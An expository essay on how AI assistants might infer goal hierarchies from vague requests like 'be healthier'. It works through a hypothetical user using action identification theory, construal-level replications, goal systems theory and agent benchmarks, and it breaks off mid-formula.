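# Inferring goal hierarchies: from abstract values to concrete actions

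## The problem of turning "be healthier" into something to do

People usually pursue goals at several levels at once. Someone out for a run is moving her legs, getting exercise and perhaps trying to stay alive for her grandchildren. A goal hierarchy is the set of these goals and the links between them. The levels start to matter when one person asks another for help. People often state an aim near the top ("be healthier", "sort out my finances"), but the help consists of actions near the bottom, such as making a phone call, booking something or changing what's for lunch. Somebody has to work out which actions would serve the aim, and people have begun to give that work to AI systems.

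Mara, a hypothetical 45-year-old with a desk job, tells an AI assistant that she wants to be healthier. She gets out of breath climbing the stairs with her daughter, values family dinners, and goes to a gym with a friend. She also has a bad knee, which she has not mentioned.

Mara's sentence doesn't specify an action, and anyone choosing one would first need to know more, including what she means by health. She might want to sleep better, climb the stairs with enough breath left to talk, or lower her risk of heart disease in twenty years. Many people who say they want to be healthier mean that they want to lose weight, but an assistant that assumed this about Mara could easily be wrong.

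Even if she did mean the stairs, the cause of her breathlessness would still be unknown. Lack of exercise is the obvious explanation for someone who sits all day, but asthma and anaemia also make people breathless, and in that case the first step would be a doctor's appointment. Getting healthier could also interfere with other things she cares about. Evening training takes time from family dinners, a strict diet changes what those dinners are like, and running puts stress on her knee. "Healthier" also has no clear endpoint. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents cope when researchers remove information from their instructions, counts a goal as underspecified when the agent does not know "what output to produce or what counts as completion". Mara's request leaves both unclear.

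It would be unfair to blame Mara for the gaps in her request. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, point out that nobody could use a request that spelled out everything. In image generation, their field, a complete description might have to go down to the level of pixels. A good request leaves things out, but problems arise when people omit something important, as Mara did with her knee. She may not know some of the missing details herself. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, note that people can hold an abstract goal without a clear idea of what success would involve, and that they discover some objectives only by acting and reflecting. They cite a 2008 study in which Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney found that people often omitted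 objectives they later recognised as important. Asking Mara for a full list of her aims would help, but the list would probably be incomplete.

### Values, goals, subgoals and actions

A value is something a person cares about in general and that no single act completes. Mara values health and family. A goal is a state of affairs that a person is trying to bring about or maintain, such as climbing the stairs with her daughter without getting breathless, or keeping up the family dinners she already has. Molinaro and colleagues use a definition from psychology that describes goals as "mental representations of desired future states". Under this definition, a goal is in the person's mind, which helps explain how someone can have a goal and describe it badly.

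"Be healthier" is phrased like a goal but, like a value, can never be completed. Much of the difficulty in acting on it comes from treating it as a goal too early.

A subgoal is a goal that a person adopts because it helps bring about a higher goal or is part of it. This distinction affects which goals may replace others. An action is a particular thing someone does, such as walking round the block at lunchtime on Monday. To operationalise an aim is to replace it with something concrete enough to act on or measure. Mara's aim could be operationalised as something to do, such as "walk for twenty minutes at lunch on workdays", or as something to check, such as "climb the stairs at home without stopping". Both leave out most of what she might have meant by health, but she needs something this concrete in order to act.

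A goal hierarchy is usually more like a network than a tree, because an action can serve several goals and a goal can serve several values. Mara's gym visits may serve both her fitness and her friendship. If an assistant replaced them with a more efficient workout at home, she might get slightly fitter but lose much of the friendship.

### Reasoning upward and reasoning downward

Working out what to do for Mara takes two kinds of inference: upward, from what she says and does to the reasons behind it, and downward, from an aim to steps that would achieve it. Molinaro and colleagues, who propose storing goals as an explicit layer between people and AI systems, use "why" for the link from a goal to the broader objectives it serves and "how" for the link to the subgoals through which someone could reach it.

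Upward inference is difficult because one action can have many possible reasons. If the assistant finds gym visits in Mara's calendar, she may be going to get fit or to see a friend. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when building the system in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, which infers people's long-term pursuits from screenshots of their computer use. They argue that more data or better models cannot always resolve the ambiguity, so they let users correct the system's inferences. In Mara's case, ten more visits with the same friend would add little, but seeing whether she goes while the friend is away would help much more, because the two explanations then predict different behavior.

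Most of the uncertainty in downward inference is about the world. Lunchtime walks, cycling and swimming might all improve Mara's breathing on the stairs. Which works best depends on exercise physiology, and which she can keep up depends on her weekly schedule. Knowing these things is separate from knowing her reasons, so Mara could understand her own reasons perfectly and still pick a useless exercise, and an excellent trainer could design a programme for an aim she does not have.

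The two directions also work together. If the gym closes, an assistant that knows only "go to the gym" will look for another gym. One that has reasoned up to "get fitter" and "see my friend" can suggest that the two friends go swimming, which would probably also be easier on the knee. Moving up a level gives more options, but at a level as high as "live well", nearly anything qualifies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks for requests to be interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, while one who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments in it.

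### When a subgoal distorts the aim

A subgoal distorts an aim if it does not advance the aim, if it damages the person's other aims, or if the person would not agree that it is what she meant. Each condition can be used as a test, and a proposed subgoal can fail one test while passing the others.

"Read an article about exercise every morning" fails on advancement. Mara could do it with almost no effort, and she might agree that it fits with being healthier, but if she does nothing else, she will be just as breathless in June.

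Training at the gym at seven, four evenings a week, would very likely improve her breathing, but she would miss most of her family's dinners together. Eating with her family is also one of her aims, though her request did not mention it, so the plan would look successful if we checked only her fitness.

Endorsement catches a different sort of mistake, in which the target may be good for Mara but reflects somebody else's idea of health. Suppose the assistant sets her a target of losing eight kilos, a doctor would approve, and she could do it without missing a single dinner. Mara might still answer that she never asked to lose weight and that she wanted to keep up with her daughter.

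The tests require different people's judgment. A physiologist may know better than Mara whether a subgoal advances the aim, since that is a factual matter, but only Mara can say whether she would endorse it. To judge the damage to her other aims, somebody has to predict the effects and Mara has to say how much they matter. Her endorsement should also be more than a quick yes to a plausible list. Askell and Carlsmith use a stricter standard when they discuss how far people should come to depend on an AI model. They say acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". The same standard suits subgoals, because Mara may resent an early alarm on the day but be glad of it on reflection, and she may like a flattering plan at first but reject it on reflection.

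None of this protects Mara if the assistant is missing a fact. "Run three mornings a week" seems to pass every test. It should help on the stairs, it doesn't affect dinner, and Mara wants to do the right thing and might well say yes. The only problem is her knee, which the assistant doesn't know about.

### States, policies, rewards and probabilities

Computer scientists who automate these inferences use a few terms, mostly from the study of sequential decisions. A state describes the situation at one moment, including whatever bears on the choice, for example that it is seven on a Tuesday evening, dinner is ready, and Mara's knee is sore. An action is anything the decision-maker can do in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, like a complete set of habits. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, and researchers use it to represent what someone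 wants. A planner is a procedure that searches for the actions, or the policy, with the highest expected total reward.

The planner's choice depends on what the reward function includes. Suppose a gym session is worth 3 points to Mara and a lunchtime walk is worth 1. Two evening gym sessions a week then total 6 points and five walks total 5, so the planner chooses the gym. Now suppose each evening session makes her miss one family dinner, and the reward function subtracts 2 points for each missed dinner. The gym falls to 6 − 4 = 2 points, the walks stay at 5, and the planner chooses the walks. The search worked correctly both times, but the first reward function left out the dinners.

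Nobody can read Mara's reward function off her forehead, so an assistant has to guess at it and revise the guess. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an explanation, after some new evidence, is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by how strongly it predicted that evidence. Suppose the assistant begins with two explanations of Mara's request, each at 50 per cent: she wants to keep up with her daughter, or she wants to lose weight. Then she mentions getting breathless on the stairs. If 60 per cent of people with the first motive would mention such a thing, and 20 per cent of people with the second, the probability that she wants to keep up with her daughter becomes

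(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If Mara next mentions the gym, and people with either motive are equally likely to do so, the figure stays at 75 per cent. This calculation divides belief only among the listed explanations, which is a serious weakness when inferring human goals. If Mara is actually worried about an illness in the family and nobody has listed that motive, the assistant can become steadily more confident in a wrong answer. Molinaro and colleagues make the related point that, outside the laboratory, a person's goals need not come from a predefined set.

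### Agents that act on one sentence

A chatbot that misreads Mara and sends her a page of advice does little harm, because she can ignore whatever does not fit. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes many steps on its own, might book classes, order groceries and move appointments before she looks at any of it. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, one prompt already led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the longest runs are also getting longer. The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's working time per turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

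People still made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in Anthropic's sessions, including what counted as done, and left about 80 per cent of the execution decisions to the agent. This division of labour suits someone who knows the subject. Sessions reached verified success 15 per cent of the time when the user seemed to be a novice, compared with 28 to 33 per cent when the user was rated intermediate or better.

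Most measurements of what agents can do start after someone has settled the aim. The evaluation organisation METR rates agents by "time horizon", the length of task it expects an agent to complete half the time, measured by how long human experts take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the test tasks as "self-contained and well-specified", with success criteria that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months in the original measurements, and the update added tasks that call for judgment. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs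 useful. "Be healthier" is much closer to that kind of task than to fixing a bug when a test can check the fix.

Experienced users compensate by writing more. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to brief both a human colleague and an AI system on a long project. The participants gave the colleague a statement of intent and room to explore, but they gave the AI system rigid, exhaustive instructions because they doubted that it could infer what they wanted. Mara cannot write such instructions because she does not know the steps.

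Pu and colleagues tested how missing details affect performance, using tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model, could solve with full instructions at least once in three attempts. With one or two pieces of information removed, it solved 47 per cent of them, and 78 per cent when it could question a simulated user. The size of the fall partly reflects the test's design, because the researchers deliberately filled half the set with cases where agents consistently failed without the missing piece. The incomplete recovery when the model could ask questions is more informative. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three agents that search the literature and write reports. Given vaguer questions, the agents relied more on assumptions from their training and often went ahead without asking. Their reports stayed faithful to the evidence they cited but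 served the user's actual need less well. For Mara, that would mean a soundly referenced health plan that doesn't fit her needs.

Missing information is only part of the problem, however. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 computer tasks. Average task completion fell from 0.689 to 0.441 when simulated users put the tasks into their own words. Requirements the user never mentioned explained only 17.1 per cent of the cases that lost points. In 59.9 per cent, the agent acted on what the user said but got some of it wrong.

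Gaps also differ in how an agent could fill them. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, the user's history reveals some of the missing details and only the user can supply the others. Mara's gym visits may well be in her calendar, but unless some record mentions the knee, the assistant will have to ask.

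## How people describe the same action at different levels

If someone stopped Mara at the entrance to the gym and asked what she was doing, she could truthfully answer that she was opening a door, going to the gym, getting some exercise or seeing a friend. Action identification theory, which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed in the 1980s, concerns which of these descriptions a person has in mind while acting and how that affects the action. Vallacher and Wegner call each description an "act identity". Low-level identities describe how someone performs the action, and high-level ones describe why they perform it or what effect it has.

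An assistant that advises Mara also has to choose a description. It could tell her to get fit, to use the rowing machine, or to push with her legs before she pulls with her arms. All three could describe the same twenty minutes on Monday, but one might help her more than the others.

### The "by" test

Vallacher and Wegner ranked descriptions of an action using the word "by". According to *The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984), description A is higher than description B if it makes sense to say that a person does A by doing B. For example, a person sees if someone is home by pushing a doorbell, and pushes the doorbell by moving a finger. Seeing if someone is home is therefore a higher description than pushing a doorbell, and the ranking can't be reversed because nobody pushes a doorbell by seeing if someone is home.

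Philosophers had already used the word this way. In 1957 Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who poisons a household by filling its water tank, fills the tank by working a pump, and works the pump by moving his arm. In her view he performs one action with four descriptions, and the action can be intentional under some descriptions and not others. For example, a man who doesn't know the water is poisonous still fills the tank on purpose. Alvin Goldman's 1970 theory of action keeps the ordering but counts four acts instead of one, and the psychological theory works on either view.

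A description of an action is high-level or low-level only in relation to another description. "Exercising" is above "lifting a dumbbell" and below "getting fit". The same action can also fit under several higher-level descriptions. Someone making the same hand movement to open a door may be going to work, checking for squeaks or letting in fresh air.

Wegner and colleagues saw something like this branching when they asked students to rate descriptions of going to college. Students who agreed with one low-level description, such as "taking notes in class", tended to agree with the others, and the ratings had an internal consistency of 0.80 out of a maximum of 1. Agreement with one high-level description, such as "becoming independent of my parents" or "spending money", did not predict agreement with the others well, and the internal consistency of these ratings was only 0.33.

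### Which description people have in mind

The theory has three principles. First, people keep an action going according to the description uppermost in their minds. Someone who thinks of eating as "overcoming boredom" may stop when the phone rings, while someone who thinks of it as "finishing my dinner" will probably come back to the plate. Second, when a higher and a lower description are both available, people tend to adopt the higher one. A gambler who could win a million dollars is unlikely to think of himself as throwing dice. Third, when people can't keep an action going under their current description, they switch to a lower one. An inexperienced cook who sets out to cook a meal is soon thinking about boiling water, or about where the kettle is.

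Because of these opposing tendencies, a person can move from an action's broad meaning to its details and then to a different broad meaning. Wegner and colleagues describe telephone interviews with people at various stages of getting married. A month before the wedding, "expressing my love" was a popular description. People interviewed the day before described getting married as hiring a photographer, getting a special outfit and saying vows. A month after the wedding, the descriptions were broad again, but a different one, "getting problems", had become more common. Wegner and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews show a sequence but don't show that one stage causes the next.

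Researchers tested whether difficulty leads people to describe an action at a lower level by making a familiar act awkward. Thirty-two students drank coffee, some from ordinary cups and others from cups fixed to the top of a can full of rocks. Each cup and can together stood about 20 centimetres high and weighed half a kilogram. Afterwards the students rated 30 descriptions of what they had done. Low-level descriptions such as "swallowing" received 55 per cent of the rating points from students with the awkward cups and 43 per cent from the rest. "Promoting my caffeine habit" and a related description received 8 per cent and 12 per cent respectively. In a similar experiment, the same research group gave some people chopsticks to eat Cheetos, a snack usually eaten with the fingers. The chopstick users were more likely to describe the movements of eating than its purpose.

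Dewitte and Lens (1999), in *Determinants of the Action Identification Level and its Influence on Self-Control*, manipulated how competent people felt at a task. Those who felt competent described it at an intermediate level, while those who felt incompetent described it at either a low or a high level. So a person who is struggling may talk about the details, as the theory predicts, but may instead talk in general terms.

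A task can be difficult in more than one way. In *What am I doing?*, Potts and Carlson (2022) had people memorise sequences of letters and report them by moving a cursor to targets. The researchers made aiming harder by shrinking the targets, and remembering harder by changing the sequence each time. Both changes affected how people described the task, though the results differed in some ways from the earlier findings. At the gym, Mara could likewise have trouble using an awkward machine or remembering which exercise comes next, and she would need different help for each.

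### Accepting a suggested meaning

Wegner and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens after people shift to thinking about an action's details. They reasoned that details are dull, so people will adopt almost any broader meaning available, including one they would otherwise have dismissed.

In one experiment, 61 students listed things they did either as part of going to college, such as studying, or as a result of it, such as preparing for a career. Each student then read a short article, falsely attributed to *The New York Times*, about a study that found college had either improved or worsened graduates' sex lives. Students who had listed parts of going to college believed both versions more, averaging 11.9 for the positive version and 11.4 for the negative one on a scale from 3 to 21. Students who had listed results averaged 10.9 and 8.3.

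Even the more receptive group was roughly neutral on average, since the midpoint of the scale is 12. The experiment also lacked a control group that made no list, which leaves two possible explanations for the difference. Thinking about details may have opened students to the article, or writing down their own reasons may have committed the other students to those reasons and made them harder to persuade. Wegner and colleagues raised the second explanation and designed their next experiment to avoid it.

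That experiment used the awkward cups again. The participants were 40 daily coffee drinkers who didn't know their coffee was decaffeinated. After drinking it, each filled in a leading questionnaire. Half rated how certain they were of 17 statements such as "Coffee makes me want to go out and do things", and half rated statements that coffee made them avoid stimulation. They then listened to music through headphones at a volume they chose, which the experimenters secretly recorded.

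Among people who had used the awkward cup, those given the questionnaire about seeking stimulation chose an average volume of 5.47 on a scale from 1 to 7, and those given the opposite questionnaire chose 4.03. Among people with normal cups, the averages were 4.22 and 5.20, a difference in the opposite direction that was not statistically significant. Each group had only 8 to 13 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are not very reliable.

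Each version of the questionnaire included a statement that coffee made the person either enjoy loud music or prefer soft music. People with the awkward cup rated their certainty about this statement at 2.43 out of 5, compared with 1.74 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those with the awkward cup still adjusted the volume as the statement suggested, without being sure it was true.

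### When a high-level description helps

If people switch to a lower-level description because an action is hard, that description should help them do it. In *That's Easy For You to Say*, Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza (1989) cite an earlier study in which students taking a difficult exam did better if they thought of it as reading questions than if they thought only of earning a grade or showing their intelligence. But students who are doing well may find it easier to concentrate on the questions. To separate cause from effect, Vallacher and colleagues ran an experiment on public speaking.

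In one experiment, 52 students read out a prepared speech in favour of tougher penalties for cheating. Half believed that the people who would watch the recording already agreed, which made persuasion easy, and half expected a sceptical audience. Some students in each group were told to concentrate on being persuasive. The others had to watch for a red light that was said to blink when their voice was too weak, but in fact blinked ten times at random. Raters who did not know the hypotheses then counted stammers, "ums" and silences of more than two seconds.

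With the friendly audience, students who concentrated on persuading made an average of 6.85 such errors, and students who watched the light made 11.31. With the sceptical audience, those who concentrated on persuading made more errors (10.85 against 8.15), but this difference was not statistically reliable. The students' anxiety ratings gave clearer support. In front of sceptics, students who concentrated on persuading rated their anxiety at 5.42 on a seven-point scale, and those who watched the light rated theirs at 3.71.

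A blinking light is an odd way to make people think about details, because it also interrupts them. But if it had only distracted the students, those with the harder task should have suffered most, and they did no worse. The results are better evidence that thinking about details worsens performance on an easy task than that it improves performance on a difficult one. They also concern how smoothly people read a text aloud, not how well they persuade, since there was no real audience.

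### People who habitually think high or low

Some people may lean towards one level whatever they are doing. In *Levels of Personal Agency*, Vallacher and Wegner (1989) measured this tendency with the Behavior Identification Form, which lists 25 actions and offers a low-level and a high-level description of each. For locking a door, the low-level description is "putting a key in the lock" and the high-level one is "securing the house". A person's score is the number of high-level descriptions they choose. Vallacher and Wegner called people with high scores high-level agents, and studied how scores related to competence, planning versus impulsiveness, and how far people's actions reflect their self-image.

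If an assistant gave Mara the form, her score would be a poor guide to the right level of description for any particular step. The score averages over actions such as locking doors and making lists, but in Vallacher and Wegner's theory the useful level depends on how hard the particular action is for her. She might score high because she thinks broadly about her household, yet still need to be told where to put her feet on a rowing machine.

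The form has also become the most widely used measure of abstract thinking in research on construal level theory. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed this theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, less likely, or connected with people unlike themselves. For example, people might think of a friend's wedding as a celebration of love when it is a year away, but think about what to wear and how to get there the day before. This resembles the interviews about getting married, but construal level theory attributes the focus on details to the event being near, whether or not anyone finds it hard, while action identification theory attributes it to difficulty.

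The evidence is now weak that people describe an action more abstractly when it is further away in time or space, or less likely to happen. An assistant therefore has little basis for talking to a user about purposes when a plan is for next year and about movements when it is for tomorrow. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the effect with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. In the original experiment on time, with 32 participants, people who imagined acting next year chose more abstract descriptions than people who imagined acting tomorrow, by 0.92 standard deviations. In the replication, the difference was 0.08. For distance in space, it fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and for likelihood, which had no suitable original study to repeat, it was 0.03.

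For social distance, the effect was the opposite of what was predicted, at −0.27. Pretests had shown that the two options on the form often differed in how positive they sounded as well as in how abstract they were. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive the options sounded, the effect of social distance disappeared. This is a problem for anyone who uses the form, since a person may choose "securing the house" partly because it sounds more positive.

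In defense of the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the replication, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations, and reports a new study that did find an effect of time. Some of these complaints may be fair, but they don't explain why other replications have failed too. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a 2025 meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, retested 20 published studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

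The replications varied distance, not difficulty, so they don't refute action identification theory. But they are a reason for caution about the coffee, college and speech experiments, which had between 40 and 61 participants each, much like the original construal studies. Small experiments that find large effects often overstate them.

### Choosing a level for the assistant

The case for using action identification theory to choose how an assistant talks to Mara rests on four premises:

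1. People steer by the description uppermost in their minds.
2. The assistant's wording can change which description that is.
3. People do better with a high-level description of something they find easy, and a low-level description of something they find hard.
4. The assistant can tell what a person finds easy or hard.

If all of these hold, the assistant should name the purpose of the easy steps and spell out the hard ones.

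The coffee drinkers' volume settings support the claim about steering, though only for a trivial choice. The students who wrote lists provide some support for the claim about wording, since the list instructions changed how they later described college. The change was modest (26.8 against 23.8 on a scale from 5 to 35), and an assistant's advice would be only one of many things on Mara's mind. The speech experiment tests matching the description to the difficulty, and it supports leaving detail out of easy steps more strongly than adding it to hard ones.

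Judging how difficult an action is for someone may be the assistant's biggest problem. It can ask whether Mara has used a rowing machine before, but it cannot safely infer her skill from the way she talks. Dewitte and Lens found high-level descriptions among people who felt incompetent, and someone who has no idea where to begin might say "be healthier."

Even if the premises hold, they matter more for how the assistant speaks to Mara than for how it plans for her. The theory is about how people think about the actions they perform themselves. If the assistant books Mara a class, it has to get every detail of the booking right, but she doesn't need the booking described to her. Similarly, the assistant could plan down to the minute and tell her only to row for twenty minutes.

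How long Mara has to keep something up may also matter. Dewitte and Lens found that people persisted longer at an unattractive task when they described it at an intermediate level. Mara must repeat her walk every workday, so she might keep it up longer if she describes it as "my lunchtime walk" rather than as "getting fit" or a list of movements.

### Having a description in mind and endorsing it

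Even if the assistant got the level right every time, it could still infer the wrong aim, because the theory predicts which description a person has in mind, not which one they would endorse. Mara might think of her exercises as "losing weight", and that description might guide her through them smoothly, but she could still say on reflection that losing weight was never the point.

The experiments on suggestion make this objection stronger. Wegner and colleagues randomly assigned people different questionnaires, which moved their volume settings in opposite directions, so the settings cannot simply have revealed what each person had wanted from coffee all along. An assistant that suggested a meaning to Mara and then watched her act on it could likewise mistake the effect of its suggestion for evidence of what she already wanted.

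Her agreement would be weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose the assistant thinks it 50 per cent likely that she wants to keep up with her daughter, and asks her whether that is the aim. If she would say yes 80 per cent of the time when it is right, but would also say yes 70 per cent of the time when it is wrong, her yes raises the probability only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.53.

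If she would agree with a wrong suggestion only 20 per cent of the time, the same yes would raise it to 0.80.

A suggested meaning may still be right. People sometimes recognise what they want only when someone else puts it into words, and Mara might be grateful for the suggestion. So the objection leaves the theory useful for questions of wording and performance, but the choice of aim has to be settled in some other way.

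The theory does suggest settling it before the details. The college experiment points to the same order, whether its results arose because thinking about details makes people suggestible or because writing down reasons makes them harder to sway. In either case, Mara should give her reasons before the assistant starts on sets and repetitions. The assistant would do best to ask an open question, as interviewers do in laddering when they repeatedly ask why something matters, and to save its own suggestions for later.

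Mara is used to some parts of going to the gym and new to others. She has been meeting her friend there for some time, so "going to the gym" or even "getting fit" is probably enough to get her there, and a checklist for packing her bag would only annoy her. But if the new plan includes a rowing machine she has never used, "getting fit" doesn't tell her how to row. For the first few sessions she needs to hear what to do with her legs, back and arms, and the assistant should stop mentioning them once she can row without thinking about them.

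Mara may also be easiest to influence during those first sessions. "Be healthier" was always vague to her, and while she is busy with the handle and the foot straps, she may have no particular purpose in mind. If she then gets a cheerful message about burning fat, she may come to see the rowing that way for lack of another purpose, but the idea could be gone by the next session. Wegner and colleagues chose people who already had some experience of college or coffee, and warned that a beginner might have only "a fleeting grasp" of a new meaning, since the next difficulty would turn her attention back to the details. The assistant would learn more by asking Mara again in a few weeks, when the rowing has become easy, and by letting her answer in her own words.

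## How a lower goal serves a higher one

Suppose Mara answers the open question by saying that she wants to walk more, get fit, climb the stairs without stopping for breath, keep going to the gym with her friend and keep up the family dinners. Several of these goals serve others, but in different ways. Walking more would help her get fit, whereas climbing the stairs easily is part of what she means by being fit. A link is instrumental when achieving the lower goal causes the higher one or makes it more likely, and constitutive when achieving the lower goal is part of achieving the higher one.

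Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two links between lower and higher goals in Aristotle's phrase "toward the end". A cloak is toward the end of keeping warm, and a drug is toward the end of relieving pain, because each causes a result that someone has already chosen. Other things are toward an end because their existence "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the end".

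The difference affects whether achieving the lower goal guarantees progress on the higher one. Mara could walk every day for a year and be no fitter, just as a vaccinated person can still catch flu. But if she can climb the stairs easily, she already has some of the fitness she wanted. The difference also determines what can replace the lower goal. If cycling does as much for her fitness as walking, she can cycle instead. A stairlift would get her upstairs without getting her out of breath, but it wouldn't replace the climb, because climbing the stairs herself was part of the aim.

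### What causes health, and what health is for Mara

Clinical trials can show much of what causes health, and a result from thousands of other people is a reasonable starting guess for Mara. But trials can't show what health is for her. The evidence for that is her reasons and her reactions to particular cases. For example, would she call herself healthy if a doctor found nothing wrong but she was still breathless on the stairs, or if she could run ten kilometres but slept badly?

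Philosophers call this the specification of ends. Elijah Millgram describes specificationism as the view that practical deliberation consists largely of making abstract ends or rules more concrete. Henry Richardson defended such a view in the 1990s, arguing that people can reason about their final ends, and not only about the means to them, by specifying them. On this view, Mara may have no finished definition of health to report, so she works some of it out while answering.

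Mara can still be wrong about what health means. If she decided that it meant a spotless kitchen, she would no longer be talking about health. As Wiggins reads him, Aristotle treated finding and specifying the end as an intellectual problem, and thought that a self-indulgent person's choices reveal a mistaken idea of the end. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists health among "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Facts about bodies therefore limit what Mara can sensibly count as health, but leave her a lot of room to decide which aspects matter most.

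Decision analysts, who help people structure difficult choices, use questions to tell apart the links between goals. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) quotes four such questions from a textbook by Robert Clemen and Terence Reilly. The four fit into a small grid.

| | Moving up | Moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Why is that important? | How can this objective be achieved? |
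| Part and whole | Of what more general objective is this an aspect? | What do you mean by that? |

An assistant that asked only "why?" could easily confuse the rows. If it asked Mara why she wants to climb the stairs easily, she might say "because I want to be fit", which sounds like a cause and an effect. The assistant might then look for better ways to get fit and drop the goal about the stairs.

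Ralph Keeney, who developed a method that starts from values before considering options, also separates the two kinds of link. According to *Value Focused Thinking*, a summary of his book, he puts specifications in a hierarchy and causes in a network. Reducing child deaths in car accidents belongs in the hierarchy under reducing deaths in car accidents, because the children's deaths are some of those deaths. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for oil and gas engineers, Keeney gives an example of a causal chain in which following safety procedures helps ensure that a pipeline is built well, which reduces accidents and therefore deaths.

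### The family dinner

Mara's family dinners could fit into her goal hierarchy in several ways. They might be a means to health, if she eats better with her family than alone. They might be part of health, if her idea of being healthy includes being close to people. Or they might be an end in themselves, something she would want regardless of their effect on her health.

Imagining changes to the case helps show how the dinners relate to Mara's health. If she would still want them after learning that they had no effect on her health, they are more than a means. She might also have the heart, lungs and sleep she hoped for but never eat with her family. If she would then say "I'm healthy, but I miss them", the dinners lie outside her idea of health, but if she would say that a life like that isn't healthy, they are part of it.

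Mara's answers might put the dinners in more than one place in the hierarchy, since something she wants for its own sake can also improve her diet. Most people would probably give the "I miss them" answer, but that is a guess about Mara, which she can confirm or correct.

Unless Mara says otherwise, the assistant should list the dinners separately from her health, because calling all of it "health" would hide the conflict between evening training and the dinners. The distinction matters even if the dinners and her health are both parts of living well. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* discusses an "inclusive end" of this sort, a plan for satisfying a person's various desires together in an orderly way, and Mara may well have one.

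### One act and several goals

Psychologists often draw goals as a pyramid. *Aiming at a Moving Target*, a review of research on conflicts between goals, gives the example of someone who wants a career. Their subgoals include developing a business strategy, and below those are tasks such as analysing sales figures. A pyramid doesn't fit Mara well, because her gym visits serve both her fitness and a friendship. In their goal systems theory, Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues instead treat goals and means as a network in people's minds, and they name the patterns in that network.

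Equifinality means that several means lead to one goal. For Mara's fitness, these include walking, cycling and swimming. Etkin (2023), in *Variety among Means*, calls such a collection an "equifinality set". Substitutes are useful when the gym closes, but they may also make each activity easier to abandon. *Comparison of Two Theory-Based, Fully Automated Telephone Interventions*, the plan for a trial on maintaining dietary changes, uses the theory's prediction that people are less likely to maintain a goal if another seems to serve the same purpose. For example, Mara might skip her walk because she had a salad.

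A means is multifinal when it serves several goals, as the gym does. This ought to make the gym more attractive overall, but people tend to rate such a means as less effective for each goal, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In *Counterfinality*, Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018) give the example of a mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth, which people would typically expect to whiten less well than one that only whitens.

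Counterfinality occurs when a means to one goal harms another goal, as evening training would harm the family dinners. Schumpe and colleagues argue that this harm makes the means look more effective. They asked 96 Americans with tattoos why they had got one, how painful it was and how well it had achieved its purpose. People who reported more pain tended to rate the tattoo as more effective, with a correlation of 0.42. The pain need not have caused the higher ratings, since a larger tattoo may both hurt more and serve its purpose better, for example if the purpose was to annoy one's parents. In a follow-up experiment, 49 students read about a mouthwash that was described to some as burning and to others as not burning. Students thought the burning version was more harmful, and the more harmful they thought the mouthwash was, the more effective they expected it to be.

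Neither study is large or concerns exercise. But if the effects apply to Mara, she could overrate a punishing programme because it takes up many of her evenings, and underrate the gym because she enjoys her friend's company there. The assistant should ask her which goals a gym visit serves, but it has better sources than her impressions for judging how much the visit improves her fitness.

### Putting a value on a lower goal

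In a network like this, a walk's value to Mara depends on everything it affects. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula for it:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here o is an outcome, such as Mara taking a daily walk after work, and V(o) is its total value to her. The term r(o) is its intrinsic value, meaning what it is worth to her apart from its effects, and it can be negative. The outcomes x₁ to xₙ are the things the walk affects. Impact(o, x) is the difference the walk makes to her through one of them:

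Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

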